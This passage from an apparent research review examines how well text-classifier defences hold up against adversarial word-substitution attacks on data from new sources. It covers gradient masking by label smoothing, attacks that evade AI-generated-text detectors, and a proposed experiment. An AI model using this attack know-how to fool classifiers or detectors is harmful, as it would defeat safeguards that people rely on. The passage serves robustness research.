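Smoothing lowers a model's confidence, and very low confidence can itself interfere with an attack. Yang and colleagues report no temperature correction, so some of the gain might not reflect real robustness. This is a minor concern for TextFooler and BAE. The extremely underconfident model that Raina and colleagues tested gained only 3 points under TextFooler and nothing under BAE, though it gained 4.8 under PWWS and 12.1 under DeepWordBug. The smoothed models are also far less underconfident than that model. On SST-2, BERT's average confidence in the wrong answers that TextFooler produced was 63.6%.

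The gains against SemAttack are much more suspicious. Against the smoothed model trained on Yelp, SemAttack succeeded 36% of the time and TextFooler 93%, even though only SemAttack has access to the model's gradients. Against the undefended model, they succeeded 94% and 99% of the time, so the gap is very unlikely to come from SemAttack having fewer substitute words to choose from. Smoothing seems to have disabled SemAttack's search without eliminating most of the harmful word swaps.

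An attacker who can use both attacks would reduce the Yelp-trained model's accuracy to at most 6.9%, its accuracy under TextFooler, and the SST-2-trained model's to at most 1.6%. The 46% is therefore a share of a gain that mostly disappears when the attacker picks a different published attack. TextFooler may change the correct label of more texts than the other attack does, which would raise these limits somewhat. On SST-2, the texts that fooled the smoothed model were slightly less similar to the originals (average score 0.779) than those that fooled the undefended model (0.800).

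The way SemAttack searches suggests a possible cause. It follows an older method for images, which looks for the change δ that minimises

‖δ‖ + c × l(x + δ),

where l measures how far the model still is from an error and c sets how much that matters compared with keeping the change small. Smoothing compresses the scores and so shrinks l. Unless the attack raises c to compensate, it may settle for a change that is too small to flip the answer. An adaptive version would try several values of c, or rescale the scores before the search.

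Fu and colleagues found that label smoothing gave almost no real protection in image classification. Their smoothed model kept 74.8% accuracy under a standard 20-step PGD attack, compared with 51.2% for an adversarially trained model. An attack that restarted from many well-chosen points cut the smoothed model's accuracy to 0.15%, while the adversarially trained model kept 49.1%. They used α = 0.9, twice the strength that Yang and colleagues used, and images are easier to attack by gradient than text. But *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) also found that smoothing could hide gradients and inflate a model's measured robustness. No one appears to have tried restarts against a smoothed text classifier, either on its original data or on data from a new source.

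### Adversarial training and masking on new data

Yoo and Qi, like Altinisik and colleagues, tested adversarially trained models on new data but did not attack them on it. In *Are AI-Generated Text Detectors Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report the closest published equivalent to the test on smoothing. They trained detectors of machine-written text on HC3, a collection of questions with answers by people and by ChatGPT, then attacked the detectors with PWWS on HC3, on TruthfulQA (another question-and-answer set), and on a set of news articles, essays and stories.

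RMLM is an adversarially trained defence, and RanMASK classifies copies of a text with random words hidden. SCRN, the team's own detector, adds random noise to the word vectors, learns to remove it, and is trained to give equally confident predictions whatever the noise. The table shows the percentage of machine-written texts that each detector caught before and after the attack, with 200 texts per cell.

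| Detector | HC3 (training source) | TruthfulQA | News, essays and stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, undefended | 100 → 1.5 | 80.0 → 0 | 57.0 → 0 |
| RoBERTa, undefended | 100 → 38.5 | 90.5 → 6.5 | 82.0 → 0 |
| RanMASK | 100 → 50.0 | 89.0 → 1.0 | 67.0 → 2.0 |
| RMLM | 100 → 73.5 | 81.5 → 5.5 | 58.5 → 9.5 |
| SCRN | 100 → 94.5 | 86.5 → 40.5 | 94.5 → 71.0 |

On TruthfulQA, RMLM still caught four in five machine-written answers without an attack, but almost none under attack. A tester who had attacked it only on data from its training source, and had run it on TruthfulQA only without an attack, would have approved it.

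Overall accuracy hides this failure. Across human-written and machine-written texts, RMLM's accuracy under attack on TruthfulQA was 51.75%, because it still recognised 98% of the human texts while missing nearly all the machine-written ones. On all texts, its gain over BERT fell from 36 points on data from its training source to 2 on TruthfulQA. BERT is probably the fairest baseline because RMLM's clean results on new data closely resemble BERT's. Compared with RoBERTa, the gain fell from 17 points to 11.5, so 68% of it remained.

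SCRN did much better. On all texts, it beat RoBERTa, which uses the same underlying model, by 28 points on data from the training source, 30 on TruthfulQA and 33 on the news, essays and stories. Some of its success in the new genres comes from a tendency to label any text as machine-written, since it wrongly flagged 29.5% of the unattacked human texts there, compared with 17% for RoBERTa.

The noise mattered mainly on new data. Removing it lowered SCRN's accuracy under attack from 97.25% to 92% on HC3, but from 70% to 40.5% on TruthfulQA, the new source. A developer who tested only on HC3 might have dropped the noise because it seemed to help so little. However, SCRN also adds noise when it classifies a text, which can interfere with an attack, and Huang and colleagues do not report an attack that averages over repeated queries. They do find that training for equal confidence makes the variation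 between noise draws negligible.

A later comparison contradicts their results. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Kill two birds with one stone*, retrained SCRN on scientific abstracts, and it averaged 51% accuracy on unattacked text from seven new sources. Even on abstracts written by a different language model, it scored 51.5%, while plain RoBERTa scored 98%. Such a mild shift should not reduce a working detector to near-chance accuracy, so the retraining probably failed.

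Their own detector, DP-Net, also trains with noise in the word vectors and adjusts the amount during training. It scored about 91% on three new sources, whether or not random synonyms had replaced 20% of the words. The synonyms were not chosen to fool the detector, so this is weak evidence of robustness. DP-Net's score fell to 69% when a small language model paraphrased the texts. It was 93% when ChatGPT paraphrased them, perhaps because the result was still ChatGPT's writing, which the detector had been trained to recognise.

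### Defences that move without the classifier

Other studies move only part of the defence to a new source and train the classifier on the new data as usual. Gupta and colleagues did this with their rewriter ATINTER. Its protection carried over well from SST-2 to other film reviews, only partly to news, and hardly at all to MNLI. There, the SST-2 rewriter raised accuracy under TextFooler from 0.9% to 2.3%, about 11% of the gain from a rewriter trained on MNLI, which reached 13.4%. They suggest that MNLI is a harder task. They also found that training the rewriter first on Wikipedia sentences with randomly replaced words made it more effective, which might be an easy way to prepare for sources that nobody has attacked yet.

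*Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) describes a method that first trains a model to give a text and its attacked version similar vectors, then trains it on its task. When the first step used Wikipedia texts and the second used ordinary IMDB reviews, TextFooler's success rate on IMDB fell from 98.7% to 92.3%. Using texts from the target collection in the first step gave more protection.

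Certified defences still lack a comparable test, since the results for RanMASK above are accuracies under a standard attack.

### The experiment nobody has published

No published study appears to have attacked a defended text classifier on data from a new source with an attack adapted to the defence. This is the lower right-hand cell of the table at the start. The experiment would need no new methods:

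1. Choose two pairs of sources with the same classes. In one pair, the texts should be of similar length, so that length can't explain the result. In both, clean accuracy should fall noticeably on the new source.
2. Train undefended models and several kinds of defence on each source, at least three times each. Label smoothing, FreeLB++ and RS&V would be good choices, because they rely on quite different things.
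3. Fix every setting and detection threshold using the original source alone.
4. Build an adaptive attack for each defence, and let the attacker practise on texts from the new source. Spammers know their own new messages better than the filter does. Any temperature correction should also use the new texts, since the model's confidence will have changed.
5. Run the standard and adaptive attacks on the same texts, and count a text as lost if any attack succeeds. Do the same for the undefended models.

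The result would show how the two losses combine. Suppose a defence gains 30 points in the standard test, 18 on new data and 15 under an adaptive attack. If the losses add up, the gain with both difficulties is

18 + 15 − 30 = 3 points.

If each difficulty removes a fixed proportion, it is

30 × (18/30) × (15/30) = 9 points.

A gain near 15 would mean that the losses overlap, perhaps because both tests remove the same false part of the gain. Label smoothing might behave like this under SemAttack. A gain below 3 would mean that the adaptive attack does more damage on the new data than on data from the original source, for example because the attacker can exploit words that were absent from the defence's training data.

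Telling these cases apart takes more texts than usual because the comparison involves four gains, and so eight accuracies, each with its own sampling error. With 1,000 texts per test and accuracies near 30%, the margin of error on the combined effect is about 8 points, which is larger than the difference between 3 and 9. With 4,000 texts it is about 4 points. Using the same texts for every model and attack should reduce it further, and the tester can calculate by how much from the results for individual texts.
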